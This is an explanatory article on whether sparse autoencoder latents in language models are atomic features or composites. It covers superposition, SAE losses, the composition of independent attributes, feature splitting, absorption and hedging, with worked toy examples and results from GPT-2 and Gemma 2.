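# Are Sparse Autoencoder Latents Atomic Features or Combinations of More Basic Directions?

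## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what atomic means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few learned parts. It is a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can understand. Many of the parts look like single concepts. For example, one responds to Arabic script and another to mentions of Albert Einstein. Researchers disagree about whether such parts are indivisible units of what the model represents or combinations of something more basic, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because "atomic" has several different meanings.

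### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and updates the list at each layer. The list at a given layer is called the activation vector, and it has 1,280 entries in GPT-2 large and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Many sparse autoencoders take their input from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information past each layer's processing blocks.

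A single neuron, which is one entry of such a list, usually does not stand for just one property of the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, and a direction is a fixed pattern of values across all the neurons.

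This rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which usually says that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, where each weight is the strength of that feature in the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the activation vector is such a sum. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a fixed "probe" vector whose dot product with the activation vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is close to the feature's weight.

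A space of d dimensions can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other, so a probe for one also detects a little of the others that are present. These errors add up, but the total stays small if a text contains only a few of the possible features. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are present at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear reading to work. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof does not show how much of this capacity a trained model uses.

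### From activation to reconstruction

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each entry of its dictionary:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input from what is left:

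x̂ = Df(x) + c

Each column of the matrix D is a decoder direction, the vector that one dictionary entry adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The term c is another offset. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its activation rule and direction. The autoencoder learns latents, which are distinct from the features that the model may represent whether or not any latent matches them. The number of latents, called the dictionary size or width, is usually many times the number of dimensions.

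Training adjusts all these weights so as to lower a loss, which in its classic form is

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much a unit of it costs.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three latents in two dimensions, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no decoder offset. Its encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction, subtracts 1, and replaces negative results with zero. For the input (3, 1), the dot products are 3, 1 and 2.6, so the activations are 2, 0 and 1.6. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.96, 1.28). It differs from the input by 0.04 in the first coordinate and 0.28 in the second, so the squared error is 0.08. Two latents are active for this input, and L0 is the average of this count over all inputs.

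Early SAEs combined the ReLU rule, which replaces negative values with zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. In the example that sum is 3.6, so with λ = 0.1 the whole loss is 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44. The L1 sum is used in place of L0, the number of nonzero activations, because a count gives training no gradient. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty's side effects. It reduces the size of activations as well as their number, which harms reconstruction. Training could also lower the penalty without making activations sparser, by making decoder directions longer and activations smaller, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at one.

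TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the k largest activations on each input. With k = 1, the example loses its third latent, the reconstruction shrinks to (2, 0), and the squared error rises from 0.08 to 2. The rule makes L0 easy to set, but it allows simple and complicated inputs the same number of latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets that number vary by keeping the n × k largest activations across a training batch of n inputs. Suppose the input (1, 1), whose only positive activation is 0.4, joins (3, 1) in a batch of two with k = 1. TopK keeps one latent for each input, at a total squared error of 3.04. BatchTopK keeps two for (3, 1) and none for (1, 1), and the total falls to 2.08. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the result for one input does not depend on the others in its batch.

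Under each of these rules, an SAE does well when it reconstructs activations accurately with few active latents. No term in the loss measures whether a latent corresponds to a concept or whether it could be broken into simpler parts.

### The hope for true features

Early results suggested that sparsity might be enough. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to Arabic script in a way that no single neuron did. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and the share rose to 98% at high activation.

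Larger dictionaries tended to divide latents into more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. They called these the "true features" and took a small dictionary to be a coarser summary of them. They stayed agnostic on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also allowed that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question on some versions of the theory, such as those with continuous families of features.

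Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set, complete means that it leaves out no feature the model uses, and atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. A dictionary could consist entirely of indivisible latents and still miss half of what the model represents, or it could cover everything with latents that are themselves compounds. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

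### One concept with two parts

The main thing researchers could check in 2023 was whether latents are monosemantic, that is, whether each responds to one coherent concept. But a monosemantic latent need not be atomic. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask give an example in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. In a world of coloured shapes, circle, triangle and square each have a direction, and so do white, red, green and black. A latent for "red triangle" can be monosemantic, since it is active only on red triangles and its concept is easy to recognise from examples, even though its direction is the sum of the directions for red and triangle.

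A polysemantic latent and a composite one therefore fail in different ways. A polysemantic latent is active on things with no evident connection, such as citations and Korean text. The things that activate a composite latent plainly belong together, so inspecting them does not reveal that its direction has parts. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, requires an atomic latent to represent a single coherent concept, which is close to the definition of monosemantic, but then trains for a geometric property of directions. Levinson also concedes that a latent for Einstein, which blends "scientist", "German" and "famous person", may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

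### Three senses of atomic

The geometric sense concerns only a latent's decoder direction. A latent is atomic in this sense if combining a few directions that it shares with other latents does not approximate its own direction well. The test must limit both how many directions can be combined and how many there are to choose from, because with as many candidates as latents, each latent's own direction could be one of them. In Levinson's set-up for GPT-2 large, a second dictionary of 1,800 directions has to rebuild 20,480 decoder directions, using about eight for each. Eight random directions in 1,280 dimensions would capture less than 1% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector, so a good fit from so few is informative. Atomicity in this sense is a matter of degree, because the approximation can be more or less close.

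A feature is atomic in the statistical sense if it belongs to the sparse dictionary that the data uniquely determine. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of a few directions from some large set, and prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other comparably economical dictionary describes the same activations. Among coloured shapes, "red" and "triangle" are atoms because red circles and green triangles also occur. If every red thing were a triangle and every triangle were red, no amount of data could separate the two features, and "red triangle" would be as good an atom as "red" or "triangle".

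A direction is atomic in the computational sense if the model itself uses it as one unit, so that earlier layers add it as a whole and later layers respond to the whole rather than to its parts separately. Bricken and colleagues raised this question about latents for the word "the" in physics texts, as distinct from "the" in mathematics. The model may represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the pressure for sparsity may have led the SAE to combine them. But a model that kept them separate would have to add two effects on its next-word prediction, one favouring words that follow "the" and one favouring words common in physics. A single unit for the pair allows a sharper prediction than the sum. Bricken and colleagues thought it likely that models use such combined units to some extent.

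That case shows how a latent could be atomic in one sense but not in another. If they are right, the latent for "the" in physics is one unit of computation. Its direction could still lie close to those of its neighbours, because latents that favour similar next words tend to have similar directions, and a geometric test might well detect shared parts. The angles between directions also don't determine which direction is the compound. In the small dictionary above, (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second, but (0, 1) is also 1.25 times the third direction minus 0.75 times the first. Choosing between these descriptions requires a further criterion, such as a ban on subtraction or a count of how often each latent is needed.

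The angles between decoder directions also don't determine how the model reads them. Garg and colleagues point out that, for features to be read cleanly, each feature's direction must be nearly perpendicular to the probes for other features, but not necessarily to those features' directions. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the directions overlap considerably. Yet the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) gives 0 on "cat" and 1 on "happy". A later layer with these probes would treat the two features as wholly separate despite the overlap.

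Showing that a latent is atomic in the statistical sense also doesn't show that it is atomic in the computational sense, because an SAE is trained on activations and not on what the rest of the network does with them. Bricken and colleagues note that latents could in theory reflect structure in the training text that has no bearing on the model's function, so they checked how removing a latent's contribution changed the model's predictions. A recovery method can also extract more than the network can use. In principle, a non-linear procedure can recover k active features out of m from a number of dimensions on the order of k log(m/k), whereas Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs nearly k² in place of k. With a number of dimensions between those two figures, an analyst could exactly recover some dictionaries that a layer reading by dot products could not use. Conversely, the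 model may use separate weights for two features that always occur together in the data, and only an intervention would reveal this.

Peng and colleagues hold that atomic features exist and that larger SAEs find more of them, provided the sparsity is suitable. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are often composite and that finding canonical units, if there are any, requires other methods. Bart Bussmann and colleagues lean towards another view, that no level is privileged. They compare latents and their parts to the levels of description in the natural sciences, where atoms and molecules are each the right unit for some purposes.

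## Why independent attributes end up in one latent

Colour and shape are independent if an object's colour gives no information about its shape. Even then, a wide SAE can often reach a lower loss by learning a latent for each pair, such as "blue square", than by learning a latent for each colour and a latent for each shape. Leask and colleagues credit this prediction to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), among others, and illustrate it with three colours and three shapes.

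### Six latents or nine

Suppose that red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle have six perpendicular directions of length one, and that every input has one colour and one shape, each at strength 1. The activation vector for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. In a dictionary with one latent per attribute, "blue" and "square" are both active at 1, so L0 and the L1 norm are both 2. A dictionary with one latent for each of the nine colour-shape pairs has a "blue square" latent, whose direction is the same sum divided by √2 to give it length one. Only this latent is active, at √2, so L0 falls to 1 and the L1 norm to about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly.

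When every decoder direction has length one, the L1 penalty equals the length of a path from the origin to the reconstruction, with one segment for each active latent. Separate colour and shape latents follow two sides of a square, while a combined latent takes the shorter diagonal, which lowers the penalty. Since a straight line is the shortest path, the exact reconstruction of any input with the smallest penalty uses one latent that points directly at that input. This holds even when colour and shape are independent, but all nine pairs then occur, so the dictionary needs nine latents to cover them.

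An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the combined latents. The "blue square" latent needs a weight of 1/√2 on the blue and square directions and −1/√2 on the other four. A blue square then gives √2, while every other coloured shape gives 0 or less before the ReLU and leaves the latent inactive. Adding a decoder offset equal to the average of the nine inputs lowers the two L1 penalties to 1.63 and 1.15, but their ratio is still √2.

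### The price in dictionary entries

Representing n colours and m shapes takes n + m latents if each colour and shape has its own, and n × m if each latent represents a colour-shape combination. With ten of each, that is 20 latents or 100. The gap widens quickly with more attributes. Ten attributes with ten values each need 100 separate latents, of which ten are active on each input. Merging the attributes in pairs takes 500 latents, halves L0 to 5 and lowers the L1 penalty from 10 to 7.1. Merging them in groups of five takes 200,000 latents and lowers the penalty to 4.5. The widest SAE that Leask and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small had 98,304 latents, which is more than enough for merging in pairs but too few for merging in groups of five.

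A spare latent can represent either a combination of features or a feature that the dictionary lacks. Till (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, described this trade-off with two common features, one rare feature and three latents. If the two common features occur together often enough, using the third latent for their combination may reduce the loss more than using it for the rare feature, which then gets no latent.

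In the coloured-shapes example with λ = 0.1, adding a "blue square" latent to the six separate ones lowers the loss by about 0.059 on one input in nine, or 0.0065 on average. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1 each time the feature occurs, so it lowers the average loss less than "blue square" does if the feature occurs on fewer than about 0.7% of inputs. Combining less common attributes helps much less. Two independent features that each occur on 1% of inputs occur together on only 0.01% of them, and a latent for the pair lowers the average loss less than a latent for a missing feature that occurs once in 150,000 inputs. The pressure to combine independent attributes should therefore be strongest for very common ones.

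### The same pressure under TopK

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so combining attributes in one latent doesn't help merely by lowering the total activation. It helps because only k latents can be active on each input. Suppose that each coloured shape also has a size, with its own perpendicular direction at strength 1, and that k = 2. Separate latents can represent only two of the three attributes, which leaves a squared error of 1 out of a squared length of 3. A "blue square" latent and a size latent can represent all three with zero error. Under BatchTopK, combining attributes on one input could also free an active latent for another input in the batch.

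With k = 3, the separate latents also reach zero error, so the incentive to combine attributes disappears, whereas an L1 penalty creates one at any level of sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that a BatchTopK SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Too high an L0 also leads to degenerate solutions that mix features. These findings concern correlated features, so the case that TopK combines independent ones rests on the slot arithmetic.

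### When the strengths vary

So far blue and square have had the same strength. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, the best activation for the combined latent is 1.06, which leaves a squared error of 0.125, or 10% of the input's squared length of 1.25. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly, with an L1 penalty of 1.5λ. At these activations, the combined latent has the lower loss only if λ is above about 0.28.

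The other eight pair latents can't remove the error completely, because each adds colour and shape in equal amounts, so no mixture of them contains twice as much colour as shape. This imbalance matters less with TopK. With k = 1, a separate latent for blue would leave out the square entirely, giving a squared error of 0.25, so the combined latent is still better. It stays better until the weaker attribute falls below about 41% of the stronger.

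Additional latents can cover different proportions of blue and square. One direction midway between the two leaves up to half the squared length unexplained when one attribute is almost absent. Three directions, at 15, 45 and 75 degrees from blue, leave at most 7% unexplained. Till anticipated that a wide SAE might learn many combinations of the same features with only slightly different meanings. Composition therefore takes more latents when the attributes' strengths are independent, but it is still possible.

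### The first toy-model experiments

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on synthetic data whose features they had chosen. Each input had four entries, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. Exactly one x and one y were nonzero, and all four pairs were equally likely. They trained a small network to compress the four entries into two hidden values and reconstruct them. The network stored x₁ and x₂ as opposite directions on one axis and y₁ and y₂ as opposite directions on the perpendicular axis. They then trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the hidden values, at five learning rates and five penalty weights.

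In the first experiment, the two strengths in each input were always equal. The SAEs strongly favoured the diagonals, which are the composed pairs, and only one of the five plotted runs found any of the original features. A commenter named Lawrence objected that every data point lay on a diagonal, so the diagonals were better candidates for the features of that dataset. He also showed that using the diagonals lowers the total activation from 2A to √2A when both strengths are A. Anders agreed that the SAEs had not really been learning composed features in that case.

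The second experiment drew the two strengths independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The SAEs found the composed pairs more cleanly than before, although by the argument about unequal strengths those pairs should have become less attractive. This is probably because the set-up is two-dimensional and x₁ and x₂ are opposites, so two neighbouring diagonals can together reconstruct any input exactly. For example, the vector (1, 0.5) is 1.06 times one diagonal plus 0.35 times the next, which gives an L1 penalty of 1.41, compared with 1.5 along the axes. Averaged over all strengths, the penalty is 0.94 with the diagonals and 1 with the axes.

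This makes the experiment weaker evidence than its title suggests. Two sets of four directions both describe the data completely, and the SAE learned the set with the lower L1 penalty. The experiment doesn't show a wide dictionary using extra latents to merge attributes that have separate dimensions, as in the example of the nine pairs. Another commenter, Ali, pointed out that the hidden values contain no information about which axes the experimenters had in mind, and counted the four diagonals as a success. Anders considered them a failure, because people use SAEs hoping to recover the underlying features.

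A third version of the data let one feature appear alone in 75% of inputs. True features then appeared more often in the runs with the lowest loss, but not reliably, and no learning rate or penalty weight consistently produced them. With only four latents and exact reconstruction, the axes would have had a lower loss than the diagonals this time, because their average L1 penalty was 0.63 compared with 0.77. Some of the composed solutions may therefore have come from training that failed to reach the lowest loss. Till had raised that possibility about the first experiment, where few runs came close to the diagonals that would have minimised the loss. The team also tried two penalties on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, and neither helped in this small model.

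### Which dictionary minimises the loss

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) analyses the L1 loss mathematically, without an encoder, by giving each input the nonnegative activations that minimise the loss. Dorrell distinguishes the dictionaries that training can converge to from the dictionary with the lowest loss overall, which the toy experiments did not separate.

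Dorrell derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy. These conditions relate the cosine similarities between decoder directions to how the other latents behave while a given latent is off. They hold if, while any one latent is off, the others still reach the extremes of their range. Independent attributes that are often absent meet this requirement whatever the angle between their directions. The values of a single attribute, such as colour, exclude one another, but their latents also satisfy the conditions if their directions are perpendicular and some inputs have no colour. If every input has a colour, perpendicular colour latents don't satisfy the conditions. Instead, the offset absorbs the average colour, and for three equally common colours the directions end up 120 degrees apart. Separate colour and shape latents arranged this way still satisfy the conditions. Training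 may therefore keep separate latents even where combined ones would have a lower loss.

Whether a spare latent would help depends on the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction leaves out. Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ times the sum of the activations and shows that a local optimum is also the global one if no input has a residual longer than λ. When blue and square have separate latents, the penalty reduces both activations by λ on a blue square. The residual is therefore λ along blue plus λ along square, with a length of 1.41λ. This is longer than λ, and the residual points halfway between the two directions, so a new "blue square" latent in that direction lowers the loss.

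If the dictionary can be any width, the loss is lowest when each ray that contains inputs has its own latent. A ray is a half-line starting at the decoder offset. Inputs within λ of the offset need no latent. The coloured shapes at strength 1 lie on nine rays, so the narrowest dictionary that reaches the minimum loss has nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, every ratio of blue to square has its own ray, and reaching the minimum requires roughly one latent for each activation vector in the training data.

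In the nine-latent example, the loss appears to favour latents that specifically represent pairs of concepts. In Dorrell's analysis, pairs such as "blue square" are instead an intermediate stage, and latents become more specific as the SAE gets wider, until they represent individual inputs. No practical SAE is close to that limit, because the proof assumes a number of latents on the order of the square of the number of data points.

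However, extra width doesn't always produce combinations. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. The features in that data occur one at a time, so there are no combinations to learn. Dorrell also cites theoretical work by Cui and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, in which sparse training recovers the true features if they are sparse enough. Those results are compatible with the ray argument, because very sparse features rarely occur together. Parent and child concepts, such as "dog" and "labrador", pose a related difficulty because they can never be independent.

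### Signs of composition in GPT-2

Dorrell tested the local conditions on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violation among 14 million pairs of latents. But both separate and combined latents can satisfy the conditions, so the result doesn't show which kind the SAE learned.

Leask and colleagues offer more direct evidence from the same model. They matched latents in larger and smaller SAEs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, then swapped the matched groups. Putting the larger SAE's latents into the smaller one lowered L0 on average and improved the reconstruction. L0 would have stayed the same if one latent had split into two that were never active together, so the drop suggests that some of the new latents each replaced several old ones, though it could also have come from new latents being active on fewer inputs. Stronger evidence is that some latents in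 the larger SAEs matched several in the smaller ones, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square".

The 0.7 threshold limits what this comparison can detect. A direction that combines two perpendicular attributes equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a match. With three attributes, the similarity falls to 0.58, so the method would classify the latent as new information even if the smaller SAE already had a latent for each attribute.

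## How broad concepts are split, absorbed or merged

Most concepts in text are correlated with others, unlike colour and shape in the earlier examples. A labrador is always a dog, and a token in a physics paper is more likely than average to be a Greek letter. Such correlations affect an SAE's latents in three main ways. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire in certain cases, because the narrower latents that fire there already include its direction. In feature hedging, a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that the SAE has too few latents to represent separately.

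### Splitting and the shared component

Base64 is a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments on a one-layer language model, the dictionary with 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to activate on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens. One activated more on letters and another more on digits. The pattern in the third became clear only when the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most. Unlike the top examples for the other two, these strings contained ordinary text in ASCII, a standard code for English characters. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

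The letter and digit latents favour largely the same next tokens. They differ mainly in that the digit latent gives much less weight to another digit, probably because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. Their decoder directions are close together, as with other latents that favour similar next words. In a plot of the directions from all three dictionaries, the base64 latents form a tight cluster.

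The narrow latents keep a shared component because no other active latent supplies it. For example, suppose a base64 letter has the activation vector b + 0.5l and a base64 digit has b + 0.5d, where b, l and d are perpendicular unit vectors, and letters and digits are equally common. The best single latent points along b + 0.25l + 0.25d and leaves a squared error of 0.125 on every token. Two latents along b + 0.5l and b + 0.5d remove the error, and still only one is active at a time. Each must therefore contain b, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.8.

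Separate latents for b, l and d would also remove the error, but two of them would be active on every token. L0 would be 2 instead of 1, and the L1 penalty would be proportional to 1.5 instead of 1.12. Once the narrow latents together cover every case, a latent for b alone has nothing left to reconstruct.

So after a split, each latent's direction contains the broad concept plus whatever distinguishes its own cases. These latents are composite by the geometric test if a few shared directions, such as b, can reconstruct many of them. If the narrow latents are closer to the model's true features, as the 2023 experimenters conjectured, then b is only what several features with similar functions have in common.

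In the 2023 dictionaries, latents for technical writing both split and merged as the dictionary grew, so splitting doesn't follow a simple tree. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of general nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Another broad latent was active on every word that began with the separate token "P", and larger dictionaries replaced it with many latents for "P" in different contexts.

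### How absorption lowers the loss

Splitting does little harm if the narrow latents are easy to recognise and together cover everything the broad one did. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that is harder to notice, because the broad latent remains and still appears to represent its concept.

In a hypothetical dataset of tokens that begin with S, the parent feature "starts with S" is present on every token and the child feature "short" on 10% of them. If each latent is active whenever its feature is present, the average number of active latents (L0) is 1.1. If the "short" latent also includes the parent's direction and the parent latent is inactive on "short", exactly one latent is active on each token. L0 drops to 1.0 and the reconstruction is still exact, but the parent latent's recall, the share of S tokens on which it is active, drops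 to 90%.

Training can reach this solution by small steps. Chanin and colleagues write p for the parent's direction and c for the child's, perpendicular and of length one, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

parent latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

When the parent occurs alone, its latent has activation 1 and the child's has 0. When both occur, the parent latent has activation 1 − δ and the child latent has 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c. The error is zero for every δ. In the example, the average sum of activations is 0.9 + 0.1 × (2 − δ) = 1.1 − 0.1δ, so increasing δ lowers the L1 penalty. The average number of active latents stays at 1.1 until δ reaches 1.

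In this derivation, the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ grows. If every direction must have length one, the child latent's activation has to rise to √(1 + δ²) instead. The average then falls from 1.1 to 1.04 rather than 1.0, but it still falls at every step.

Absorption requires fewer dictionary entries than merging independent attributes. A "blue square" latent requires a separate entry because blue and square also occur apart. The "short" latent is already in the dictionary, and it can include the direction of its parent feature, "starts with S", without causing errors because "short" always starts with S.

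The child latent is the composite here, because its decoder direction contains both the child and parent features. The parent latent's decoder direction still contains only the parent feature, and only its encoder has changed. A method that decomposes decoder directions could therefore find "starts with S" inside the "short" latent, but it would not detect the change in the parent latent.

### Partial absorption in toy models

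Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with four features of strength 1, whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered them. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction. The common feature's latent then did not activate on a fifth of the inputs where it should have.

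When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent still activated in some cases where the child was present. The child latent contains a fixed amount of the parent, so the parent latent supplied the rest. With parent and child both at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22. It fell to 0.12 with the parent at 0.9 and to zero with the parent at 0.75. The child latent evidently supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction each time. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The parent latent's activation in these cases no longer measures how strongly the parent is present.

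Partial absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another run, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent latent then activated at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. In a similar toy experiment with a heavier L1 penalty, the parent latent did not activate at all when the child was present. The child latent contained parent and child in equal amounts, so an input with only the child was reconstructed as half parent and half child.

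Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The data had twelve features, including a parent present on 40% of inputs and a child present on 60% of those. The other ten were each present on 15% of inputs, so an average of 2.14 features were active per input, slightly more than the SAE's limit of k = 2. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, below the limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether absorption would occur in a BatchTopK SAE with active latents to spare.

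Absorption relies on the parent latent's encoder subtracting the child's direction while its decoder leaves that direction out. A tied SAE, which uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, can't do this without adding reconstruction error. A tied parent latent that pointed along p − c would reconstruct the parent alone as 0.5p − 0.5c, with a squared error of 0.5. In toy experiments without a language model, a tied SAE recovered all of the same four features despite the hierarchy. It also recovered all ten features in a nine-dimensional space, although the reconstruction was no longer exact.

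### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by studying the first letter of a token, a feature with known correct answers. Most of their tests used Gemma 2 2B and residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

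Each prompt gave the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new word, such as "dog". The researchers recorded the activation vector at the new word. They trained a linear probe to detect each first letter, using 80% of the words for training and the other 20% for testing. For each letter, they then chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a few, had a clearly higher similarity than the rest.

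No SAE's latents matched the probes on F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the opposite. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. But the best L0 differed between letters, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

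Low recall alone doesn't show absorption, because a latent might miss tokens for many reasons. The most detailed evidence of absorption comes from one SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 identifies tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but doesn't activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it adds about as much of the probe direction as latent 6510 usually does.

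The researchers then ablated the latents active on "short", setting each one's activation to zero in turn. They measured how much this changed the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect near 0.5. When they removed only the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent to spell the word. This is evidence that the latent is composite computationally as well as geometrically, since later layers respond to one of its parts.

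Geometric methods could easily miss the part of the parent feature that the latent contains. A cosine similarity of 0.12 between the probe and the latent means that the probe direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the latent's squared length, although it accounts for nearly all of the latent's effect on spelling. The parent's share may be larger than 1.4%, because a probe need not point along the feature it detects.

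### Measuring the absorption rate

Before Chanin and colleagues could count such cases automatically, they had to rule out ordinary splitting. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, so a token that one missed might be covered by the other. They trained classifiers on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each. Such splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

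They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's latents were silent, and estimated the effect of ablating each latent that was active on these tokens. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. If a probe correctly identified 1,000 S tokens and 40 of them were absorbed, the rate would be 4%, even if the S latents had missed another 100 tokens for other reasons.

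The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that a wide range of values gives similar results. Their measure is conservative because it ignores both cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction and cases of partial absorption, since it requires the main latents to be completely inactive. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

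Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. They varied greatly from letter to letter and showed no clear pattern across layers. The L1 and TopK SAEs trained on the other models also showed absorption. The version of *A is for Absorption* presented at NeurIPS 2025 covers hundreds of SAEs and concludes that changing their size or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem.

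A bigger dictionary may not come closer to a model's true features, because adding latents can make a general latent such as "starts with S" less reliable. A wider SAE has more latents for single words, and each can absorb the features that always accompany its word. The tests reached only about 65,000 latents, however, and Peng and colleagues argue that the lost general latents return at much larger widths.

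The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the true first letter and turning on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the effect was substantial on average, but it was complete for some tokens and absent for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, since turning off a first-letter latent has no effect on a token where it was already inactive. The edits worked better with narrower SAEs, which also fits the finding that absorption increases with width.

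### Too few latents

A small dictionary has fewer narrow latents to absorb a parent's direction, but it can leave correlated features without latents of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a latent then mixes in the features correlated with its own. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

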